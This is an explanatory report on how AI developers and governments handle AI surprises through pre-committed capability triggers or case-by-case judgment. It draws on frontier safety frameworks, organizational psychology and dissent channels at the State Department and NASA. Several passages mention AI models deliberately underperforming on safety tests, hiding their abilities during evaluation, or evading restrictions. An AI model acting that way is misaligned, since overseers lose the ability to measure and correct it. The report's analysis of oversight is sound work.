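# Pre-committed triggers and discretionary judgment in institutional responses to AI surprises

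## What is the difference between a trigger and a judgment call?

An AI surprise is a capability, release or incident that departs sharply from what AI developers and governments had expected and planned for. An institution can prepare for one by setting a trigger, which is a promise to respond in a particular way if a measurable condition is met. It can also use discretion, deciding how to respond case by case once the event is known. Central bankers, bank supervisors and public health agencies have long faced the same choice. It became a practical question for AI companies in late 2023, when the first of them published policies built on triggers.

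Most of these policies concern frontier AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, code, analyze and plan across many subjects. Developers test what such a model can do with capability evaluations, which range from automated question sets to laboratory studies with human volunteers. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from doing harm. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, limit who gets access, or protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy).

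### One test result, two companies

Suppose a company tests a new model a few weeks before its planned release to see whether it can troubleshoot the laboratory steps in producing a dangerous pathogen. Earlier models did worse than an untrained person with a search engine, and staff expected a modest improvement. The new model outscores most of the specialists who wrote the questions.

If the company has a trigger, its staff argued a year ago about what such a score would mean. Its policy specifies the test and a passing score, and bars release until an outside team has tried and failed to get dangerous advice from the model. The head of safety records the score, and the company postpones the release. A company without a trigger calls a meeting. Someone suggests that the questions leaked into the training data and the model has memorized the answers. Someone else mentions that a competitor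 ships next week. The company could decide to delay the release, go ahead with extra monitoring, or cancel the project, and no outsider could have predicted which.

It isn't obvious which company is safer. If the questions did leak, the trigger delays a harmless model, and the meeting might have caught the mistake. If the skill is real, the meeting gives people under commercial pressure a chance to explain it away. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute for international affairs, notes in a primer on AI commitments that a high test score may rest on brittle memorization, while a model with a low score may do much better with different prompts or tools.

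Something close to this happened in April 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that each made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it six times. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking ability, classified GPT-5.5 as having crossed it, and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access program. Anthropic tested for hacking ability but had no threshold for it, so its model's stronger result did not trigger a protocol. Anthropic could still act on the result, but any response was discretionary.

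Anthropic's hacking tests were a signpost, meaning an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a development is under way. A signpost becomes a trigger when an institution sets a level for it and promises a response if it reaches that level. In AI policy, a trigger usually takes the form of an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the commitment applies.

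### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what to measure, what level requires a response, who declares that a model has reached that level, what the response must be, and how it ends. Discretion can enter at each of these points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the GPT-5.5 decision, is detailed enough to show where.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to the additional harm a model could be expected to cause. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. The measurement also depends on test conditions. In the simulated network attack, success rises with the amount of computation a model may use, and researchers have seen no plateau. A model that fails every attempt under one limit may succeed under a higher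 one, so whoever sets the limit partly decides the result.

The level that sets off a trigger is often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the companies' definitions as largely qualitative. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which means help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. The Carnegie Endowment's worked example is more precise. It sets the level at a better than 10 percent chance of success for a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean making and releasing a weapon, so developers use easier proxy tests, and somebody has to judge how much a proxy score proves. Levels also become outdated, and each revision requires judgment again. *The California Report on Frontier AI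 Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends a mechanism for revising them.

Someone then has to declare that a model has reached a given level. At OpenAI, automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which weighs them using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the panel's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so the company judges its own product. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in the framework. Two weeks later,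 OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

Declarations are hardest in the zone of ambiguity, where tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had High biological capability, but treated the model as High. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar provisional decision by Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In both cases, people at the company decided to err on the side of caution, and the test score alone did not determine that decision.

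The required response is firmer on paper. Under the OpenAI framework, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. But the Safety Advisory Group decides what is sufficient, and the framework expressly presents its examples of safeguards as illustrations, not a checklist. Google DeepMind's first framework left even more open, according to the Carnegie Endowment, because the company would choose the measures for each threshold case by case.

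How a response ends gets the least attention. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls how long the halt lasts. A response can end early through an escape clause, a written condition under which an institution may set its commitment aside. The Carnegie Endowment suggests one for when a developer that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

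A trigger that leaves wide discretion in all five parts only commits an institution to hold a meeting and answer a question set in advance. That commitment still has some value, but a written threshold alone is weak evidence that an institution has bound itself tightly.

### From automatic action to free judgment

Real arrangements form a scale, according to how much the institution has settled before the event.

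At one end, the response is automatic and needs no human decision. For example, OpenAI's training work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Automation suits events that a machine can recognize reliably and responses that are easy to reverse.

With a presumptive trigger, the response follows unless a named body gives recorded reasons against it. OpenAI uses something similar for its most serious monitoring alerts. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means they should pause when in doubt, whereas people in an ordinary meeting tend to carry on. OpenAI's description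 doesn't mention a duty to record the reasons for overriding an alert, which a full presumptive trigger would need. Legislators use presumptions too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

A duty to convene and decide requires an institution to follow a procedure but doesn't determine the outcome. The Safety Advisory Group, for example, must review the test results for every model the framework covers, but it may then find that a threshold has or hasn't been crossed, or ask for deeper research. Under a duty to report, the institution only has to tell others what it has found. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a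 model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models.

Free judgment is at the far end of the range, and OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are an example. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI announced these steps before it had declared that Astra's threshold was met, and said it wanted to take time to meet its own standards.

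The scale shows how predictable a response is and how hard it would be for someone under pressure to avoid it, not how strict the response is. The company that paused was free not to, yet it stopped valuable work for two weeks, while an automatic rule may only restart a server. One company can occupy several places on the scale at once, as OpenAI does.

### Dismissal, overreaction and hindsight

Institutions can respond to a surprise with dismissal, which means failing to act when action was needed, or with overreaction, which means taking action whose burdens outweigh the harm it prevents. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

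Both definitions need a date attached. What counts is the evidence the institution had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, when it decided. Let *p* be the probability on that evidence that the danger is real, *H* the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is justified when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Failing to act when *p* × *H* is greater than *C* is dismissal, and acting when it is smaller is overreaction. Suppose a delay costs $10 million (*C*), the possible harm is $1 billion (*H*), and the chance that the danger is real is 5 percent (*p*). The expected harm is $50 million, so the company should delay, even though the delay will look pointless afterwards in 19 out of 20 such cases.

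Estimating *H* is the hard part. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, so the method is better for exposing assumptions than for settling a dispute. People also weigh the two errors differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that when thresholds are set for outside audits, some parties would rather risk needless audits while others would rather risk missing a dangerous system.

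Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, because people who know an outcome tend to see it as more predictable than it was. If two companies see the same ambiguous test result, make the same calculation and release their models, their decisions are equally good or equally bad, even if a criminal later misuses only one of the models. But investigators will find warnings in that company's files and will probably never open the other's. Reckless releases also sometimes end well and pass for good judgment. A bad outcome is a reason to examine a decision, but it doesn't prove the decision was bad.

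"Knowable" is a demanding standard, because a company that skipped an easy and obvious test cannot use its lack of evidence as an excuse. Even a sound calculation helps little if the organization distorts its inputs. This can happen through threat rigidity (narrowing information and falling back on routine under threat) or groupthink (suppressing doubts to preserve agreement). A trigger helps here because it leaves a dated record of what the institution considered sufficient evidence before it knew the outcome.

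### Surprises in timing and surprises in kind

The pathogen test result in the opening example was a surprise in timing for the company. Someone had foreseen the ability and written questions to detect it, but had expected it later. A surprise in kind is a capability or incident that nobody had listed, so no test looks for it and no policy mentions it.

An institution can write a trigger only for an event it can foresee, even if the timing surprises it, because it has to name what to measure and choose a suitable response in advance. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It puts some risks that don't meet these criteria, such as a model deliberately underperforming on safety tests, in a separate group for further research. Those risks have no thresholds yet, so an institution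 that encounters one before a threshold is set will rely largely on judgment.

A trigger might cover more surprises if it measures something very general. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research based on whether a new model breaks the trend in the overall rate of AI progress, without specifying any route to harm. Such a threshold could detect a sudden acceleration whose consequences nobody had worked out. It could oblige people to pause and investigate, but they would still have to decide which safeguard the unknown danger requires.

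The Carnegie Endowment concedes that the most important risks may be ones "that no one has thought of yet", and that institutions may best handle some dangers, particularly those that build up through many small incidents, by noticing and reacting to them. It adds that preparing for a listed danger can also help against an unlisted one. For example, strong security for model weights helps against almost any misuse that begins with theft. OpenAI found its own list insufficient in August 2026. Its framework had defined Critical hacking ability more than a year before Astra, but after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework.

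## Why do organizations dismiss surprises or overreact to them?

Deciding whether *p* × *H* exceeds *C* is easy once someone has estimated all three honestly. In an organization, the estimates come from people with deadlines, bosses and reputations, and a surprise puts those people under unusual strain. Psychologists and management researchers have several theories, some of which try to explain why organizations carry on as before and others why they rush into action, but the evidence for them is uneven.

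### Threat rigidity

The best-known account of how organizations respond to threat is Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's (1981) *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize its definition of a threat as an external event that people expect to harm their vital interests. People under threat take in less information because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. Control also tightens, as decisions move up the hierarchy to fewer people. As a result, the organization falls back on what it has practiced most.

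When senior managers at an AI company learn of a rival's startling new model, they might stop reading reports from outside the core product teams, take back decisions they had delegated, and tell everyone to do what the company already does well, but faster. The "code red" alerts that some AI companies have declared look similar from outside.

Staw and colleagues argue that rigidity, or sticking to a familiar response, may be right when conditions have changed only a little. If someone steals an employee's password, the security team should revoke it and follow the usual procedure without debate. But rigidity makes things worse after a radical change, when past learning no longer applies. If a model has learned to hide its abilities during tests, repeating the usual tests under stricter central control will produce the same false reassurance. Later writers have often left out the point that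 rigidity can be right. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that "threat rigidity" became a term of abuse, which its inventors never intended.

The effect also depends on whom people blame. Staw and colleagues predict that if a group blames an outsider for the threat and expects to win, its members will unite behind their leaders and play down dissent. If members blame their own organization or expect to lose, they predict less cohesion and more open dissent. By that logic, doubters inside an AI company should be less likely to speak up after a rival's breakthrough than after a scandal the company caused itself.

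Staw and colleagues built the theory by reviewing other people's research. The studies of individuals were mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, and "threat" and "control" had slightly different meanings across the bodies of work they combined. They made a good case that individuals, groups and whole organizations respond in parallel ways, but left it to later researchers to test.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how eight newspaper organizations responded to the internet distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those resources. Once managers saw digital publishing as a threat, they invested heavily in it, but the same sense of threat made their routines more rigid. Head offices took control, experiments dwindled, and many of the new websites reproduced the printed paper. Gilbert (2006), in *Change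 in the presence of residual fit*, described the same paradox in a longer study of one newspaper organization. A government could repeat the pattern after an AI shock by giving a new institute a large budget but having it follow the ministry's existing routines.

Gilbert's finding has held up only in part. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate it with long-run data from book retailing and telecommunications. Managers who expected a loss spent more only if they felt they had moderate control. If they felt little control, they left spending unchanged, and this could make routines still more rigid. Managers who expected a gain also spent more, provided that the change mattered to them and they felt well able to control it. As ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change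 is necessary* points out, this contradicts Gilbert, who had thought a sense of threat was necessary.

### When losses lead to gambling

Threat rigidity implies that an organization expecting a loss will stick to what it knows, but prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, implies that it will gamble. People judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they have now, and they will take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. For example, most people would rather flip a coin to lose either $1,000 or nothing than lose $500 for certain.

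Each prediction may be right about a different kind of threat. When *Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) separated the features of a threat that matter in each theory, threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, although opportunities did not. According to *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006), prospect theory concerns the loss of something tangible, such as money, at roughly known odds, while threat rigidity concerns a loss of control when the odds are unknown. In earlier studies of how managers interpret events, perceptions of these two kinds of threat were only moderately correlated (0.50 to 0.56), so a manager can see one without the other.

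An organization's response to poor results also depends on its resources. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995 and used factory expansion to measure risk-taking, since a shipyard is expensive and hard to sell. As performance fell further below the level a firm aspired to, small firms took less risk, while large firms took the same amount or more. Audia and Greve argue that managers of small firms see poor results as a step toward bankruptcy, while managers of large firms see a gap they can close. The sample is small and covers one industry in one country, but the study measured real investments.

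Experiments are rarer. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, recruited 150 Americans online and gave each six business scenarios, some describing a threat and others an opportunity. Participants chose to innovate in 65 percent of the threat scenarios and 72 percent of the opportunity scenarios. In a second experiment of the same size, the figures were 58 and 77 percent. These results support threat rigidity, but the participants came from the general public and had nothing at stake. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), found that researchers often invoke threat rigidity without keeping to its assumptions, and have done little to develop it in four decades.

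In AI companies the two theories may conflict less than they seem to. Threat rigidity pulls organizations toward what is familiar, which is not always what is cautious. A company that releases a new model every few months has much more practice at releasing than at stopping. If it feels threatened, habit and the urge to gamble could both lead it to release.

### Groupthink and its critics

An organization can gather good information and still fail to use it when people meet to decide. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis introduced the concept of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain how able advisers had agreed to disastrous policies. His cases included the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

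In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) set out Janis's full model of groupthink. Cohesion alone isn't enough to cause groupthink, but it becomes likely when a cohesive group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who promotes a favorite option, lacks methodical procedures, and consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress makes it even more likely. The stress may come from an outside threat when members see little hope of improving on the leader's solution, or from recent failures, a task that seems too difficult, or a moral dilemma.

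The symptoms of groupthink follow from the desire to agree. Members feel invulnerable and sure of their own morality, explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who speaks up, and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity. Some act as self-appointed "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome facts.

Janis listed seven defects in decisions made under groupthink. The group considers too few options and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't re-examine the risks of its preferred choice or the merits of the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favors whatever supports its view, and makes no plan for failure. A company meeting about an AI model's alarming result on a pathogen test could show most of these defects. Staff might settle early on the theory that the questions leaked, without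 calling an outside biologist or planning for the possibility that the skill is real. Janis's remedies included having leaders withhold their preference, inviting experts, and holding a "second-chance" meeting after a preliminary agreement. Formal dissent channels rest on similar reasoning.

Janis's groupthink model is well known but has had little testing. Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly and then looked for groupthink in the record, a method open to hindsight bias. Aldag and Fuller reviewed the early laboratory studies and found little support for his central condition, group cohesion. In 1977, for example, Matie Flowers gave teams of students a crisis over school staff and trained their leaders either to be open to ideas or to insist on their own. Teams with insistent leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. But teams of acquaintances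 did no worse than teams of strangers, although Janis's theory implied that they would. As late as 2011, Rose concluded in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a historical test of groupthink by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They scored the group behavior that historians had reported in ten government decisions, then compared the scores with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful deliberation. The results matched Janis's classification of his own cases. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern, so a group can fail badly without groupthink. In a statistical analysis, they also found a strong link between faulty structures and procedures and the urge to agree, but no support for cohesion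 or a stressful situation as causes.

That result also casts doubt on Staw and colleagues' suggestion that threat might cause the poor decisions, with cohesion as a side effect. They had noticed that every case Janis built his theory on involved an outside threat. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, however, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues produced poor decisions in the laboratory by combining cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem. Cohesion and threat may matter together even if neither has much effect alone.

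In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using newly declassified records. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of small-group dynamics and understated politics, since Presidents Kennedy and Johnson were worried about their standing at home. This affects the choice of remedy, because an outside expert can correct a group that has fooled itself but will make little difference to a leader who understands the risk and accepts it for political or commercial reasons. Fuller and Aldag (1998), playing devil's advocate in *Organizational Tonypandy*, called the quarter-century of groupthink research "an unfortunate episode". Esser was less critical and thought the theory was still a useful source of ideas.

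The best-supported part of the model concerns procedure, which is also the part a trigger could change. Esser's review includes a study of the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. The jurors met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms of it, and the researchers mostly credited their methodical way of working. One jury can't establish the point, but the result is consistent with what Tetlock and colleagues found.

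### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching.

Some researchers blame groupthink for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the official investigation and found that twice as many fit the theory as contradicted it. Aldag and Fuller object that none of the statements concerned the group's cohesiveness. They add that the growing agreement as launch approached may simply have been the normal process of reaching a conclusion.

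The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years in NASA's archives. People come to treat a departure from the expected as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any damage. They investigated, found reasons to think the seal would still hold, and approved the next flight, which landed safely. Damage appeared again on later flights, sometimes worse, and each time the engineers and managers widened their idea of what was acceptable. Vaughan found that staff mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable.

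The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, in effect proposing a trigger. That was the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight, which had also suffered the worst damage of its kind. NASA's managers pressed the engineers for data showing that cold had caused the damage, but the data were patchy. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that the eve of a launch was a poor time to invent new launch criteria. Contractors normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but the engineers now had to prove that this one was unsafe. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the company's objection.

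This kind of dismissal doesn't require panic or a cohesive group, and it can begin years before the surprise. Something similar could happen at an AI company if a model evades a minor restriction during testing, the company releases it anyway, and nothing bad happens. When the next model does something slightly worse, staff might compare it with the last model instead of the original standard. However, Vaughan's evidence is one very detailed case, which drew attention because it ended in disaster.

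### Why people overreact

Normalization dulls people to a risk, while a vivid event can make them overestimate it. In the early 2000s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the typical answer only from $7 to $10.

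Frightened people respond to the size of the harm, *H*, and lose track of its probability, *p*, when judging whether *p* × *H* > *C*. Sunstein worried that this would distort law, because a frightened public will demand costly protection against remote dangers and politicians have good reason to supply it. An AI system that helped someone attempt a biological attack would cause this kind of fear. Even if the attempt failed for reasons unrelated to any safeguard, a government might ban a whole class of models within the week. Whether the ban was an overreaction would depend partly on the probability of a more successful attempt, which is the number people are least likely to discuss. A low probability wouldn't by itself make the ban an overreaction, because the harm could be large enough to justify it.

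Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser used the term "action bias" in 2000 for a preference for doing something even when the usual reasons to act don't apply. They asked people to make hypothetical environmental decisions that would help one of two sites. People preferred improving one site to preventing the other from getting worse, even though the wording made it arbitrary which site would improve. They seemed to want a gain they could call their own. Officials have a further motive to act, because voters can see an emergency decree but can't see the harm avoided by waiting two weeks for better tests.

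Action bias seems to contradict the experiments by Zürn and colleagues, in which participants whose business was under threat expected to regret a failed innovation more and were less willing to innovate. A 2007 study of football goalkeepers by Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues suggests how both can be true. Goalkeepers facing a penalty nearly always dive, although they would save more shots by staying in the middle. Everyone expects them to dive, so conceding a goal feels worse if they stood still. People may fear regret most when they depart from what others expect. Everyone expects a company to go ahead with a planned model release, and a government to act after a public disaster. The same fear of blame could therefore lead the company to dismiss a surprise and the government to overreact to one.

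Most of this evidence comes from individuals answering questions about hypothetical choices. An organization's committees, lawyers and budgets may dampen these impulses, but none of the experiments measured by how much.

### A trigger is itself a routine

No published study appears to have tested any of these theories inside an AI company or a government ministry responsible for AI. Such a study would need minutes and internal messages from before the outcome was known, which companies rarely release. Applying the theories to triggers therefore means inferring from studies of newspapers, shipyards, cabinets and NASA.

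Threat rigidity is a reason to set triggers for known dangers. If people under pressure fall back on what they have practiced, an institution can prepare a better response for them to fall back on. With a trigger in place, the head of safety who sees the alarming pathogen score doesn't have to invent a response or win an argument about leaked questions that afternoon. A threshold written a year earlier also has an authority that the Thiokol engineers' 53°F limit lacked. But the theory is about well-learned responses, and publishing a policy on a website doesn't teach anyone to follow it under pressure. If a company has released thirty models and never rehearsed a postponement, releasing is still the stronger habit.

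The same theory counts against triggers when nobody has listed the danger. Staff under threat attend to fewer things, and a list of thresholds steers their attention to the things on it. NASA's temperature limit for launches allowed air as cold as 31°F. The air was at about 36°F when Challenger lifted off, so the launch met the limit, but the limit didn't address the seals. An AI model could likewise pass every listed test while doing something that no test measures, and the clean results would make a worried engineer harder to believe. Gilbert's study of newspapers suggests that even after an institution recognizes the danger, it may spend heavily on the response it had prepared, such as more pathogen tests, when the new danger calls for different work.

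A trigger's effect on overreaction depends on when people write it. In a calm period, they can ask how likely the harm is and what they would lose by delaying, before a frightening story makes them ignore the probability. A trigger written in the week after a disaster may reflect that week's fear for years. Even a calmly written threshold can build in probability neglect if it is based only on what a model could do, and not on how likely anyone is to use it that way.

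Institutions can also get used to overriding their triggers. In July 1985, after finding especially severe O-ring damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy had the authority to waive. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's final launch, and that the senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

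## Do dissent channels get warnings heard?

A dissent channel gives staff a formal, protected way to send a disagreement past their own superiors to decision-makers. It is meant to keep leaders from being uninformed, as they were before Challenger's last launch. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, reviewed the channels at six US agencies for a watchdog group and found two types. A reporting channel only has to make leaders aware of a disagreement, while a resolution channel requires someone to investigate it and reach a conclusion. The State Department has the federal government's oldest reporting channel, and NASA has a resolution channel.

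### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel grew out of the Vietnam War. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter in 1970 opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and the letter leaked. President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers, but they kept their jobs. In February 1971 the department established a right to dissent, and over the next 14 months it added formal procedures.

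The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, lets any employee who is a US citizen send a dissent message, but excludes contractors and retirees. The message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy that the sender couldn't raise fully or in time by normal means. No supervisor has to approve it, and an ambassador who disagrees with it must still transmit it promptly. The Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff immediately sends copies to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. It must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

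Senders give their names, so they rely on confidentiality and a ban on reprisals for protection. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in a performance review. The inspector general investigates complaints, and anyone who retaliates can lose their job. But the rules do not delay the disputed decision.

In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's Dissent Channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama had resisted. Their memo leaked. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them and, according to press reports that Van Schooten and Schwellenbach cite, sympathized with their argument. US policy did not change. The diplomats had received a serious hearing at the top, which is about as much as a reporting channel can offer. It is unclear whether they were right, since strikes might have shortened the war or drawn the United States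 deeper into it. If staff can use a channel to warn that leaders are dismissing a problem, some will also use it to propose overreactions.

The cable from Kabul is a harder case because events tested its warning within weeks. On July 13, 2021, about two dozen staff at the US embassy warned that the Taliban were advancing fast and that the city could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. They asked the State Department to speed up evacuation planning and start registering Afghans who had worked for the United States, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that summer. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the cable. Kabul fell on August 15, earlier than the department would normally have sent a full reply.

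Blinken told senators that he took what he read in the channel into account, and told Congress that the cable had not predicted a collapse before the troops left. The department's own review, released in 2023, found that senior officials under both President Trump and President Biden had given too little thought to worst cases and how quickly they might follow. The warning reached the right person in time, but senior officials still didn't plan for a faster collapse than the cable described.

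Few other messages are public. From those few, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) concludes that the channel may rarely affect foreign policy. Its one exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit as an impetus for the 1995 peace agreement. Berndt and Holzer argue instead that messages often feed into policy reviews, shift timetables or influence how leaders think about the same problem years later. One is a State Department historian and the other used to oversee the channel, so they know it far better than outsiders do but also have reason to think well of it. Their recent examples remain classified, and the public messages aren't a fair sample, because a dissent that quietly changed a policy might never leak.

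The department's retired files hold 404 messages, and staff sent an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. They sent one in 2008, according to a tally in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011). A former diplomat told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that using the channel was a "nuclear option", and another had advised a colleague to use it only for the most important issue of her career.

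They had some reason for caution. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the Cyprus desk, sent a dissent about the State Department's handling of the crisis there, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had him removed from the desk almost immediately. A department board found in 1978 that an ambassador had retaliated against a labor officer, Arthur Purcell, and pushed him into retirement, but the ambassador stayed in office another three years. After the ambassador to Ireland punished two subordinates in the 1990s, she received a formal reprimand and kept her post.

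In March 2025, ten diplomats and aid officials sent a cable opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. *The Foreign Service Journal*'s *Defending Development* (2026) credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries. But one of the cable's writers said the Secretary of State had publicly denied it existed, and another called the effort apparently fruitless. A month after the cable, the State Department (2025) marked as "under review" its manual's entry for the Open Forum, the office that is supposed to check replies to dissenters.

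### NASA after Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck its wing during launch. While it was in orbit, engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the damage, but managers never obtained any images. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for a program's schedule or cost. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the system NASA eventually built, in which engineering and safety staff have their own funding and reporting lines, parallel to those of the project managers. Senior people in those lines guide dissenters through the process.

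A formal dissent at NASA is a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Both sides first agree on the facts and write their positions in a joint document. A manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal up the chain as far as the Administrator. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that this had happened at least twice.

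NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold. A manager may go ahead anyway, but only by accepting responsibility for the risk. These rules give a dissenter much more leverage than a reply from the Policy Planning Staff would. The process can be slow, and two disputes that one NASA official helped run took between four and seven months, though managers can waive the written document in urgent cases. After Challenger, NASA set up a separate, anonymous system for reporting safety hazards, which staff and contractors used 808 times in its first 33 years.

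Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts toward the International Space Station for a planned stay of eight to 14 days, and a long argument followed about whether they could return in the capsule. The official investigation, which Roberto (2026) quotes, found that leaders at NASA and Boeing had conveyed "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) recounts witnesses' descriptions of yelling in meetings and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views. So a formal right to dissent didn't prevent the kind of pressure it was designed to counter, but NASA still chose the cautious option and brought the capsule home empty.

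### Can someone be paid to disagree?

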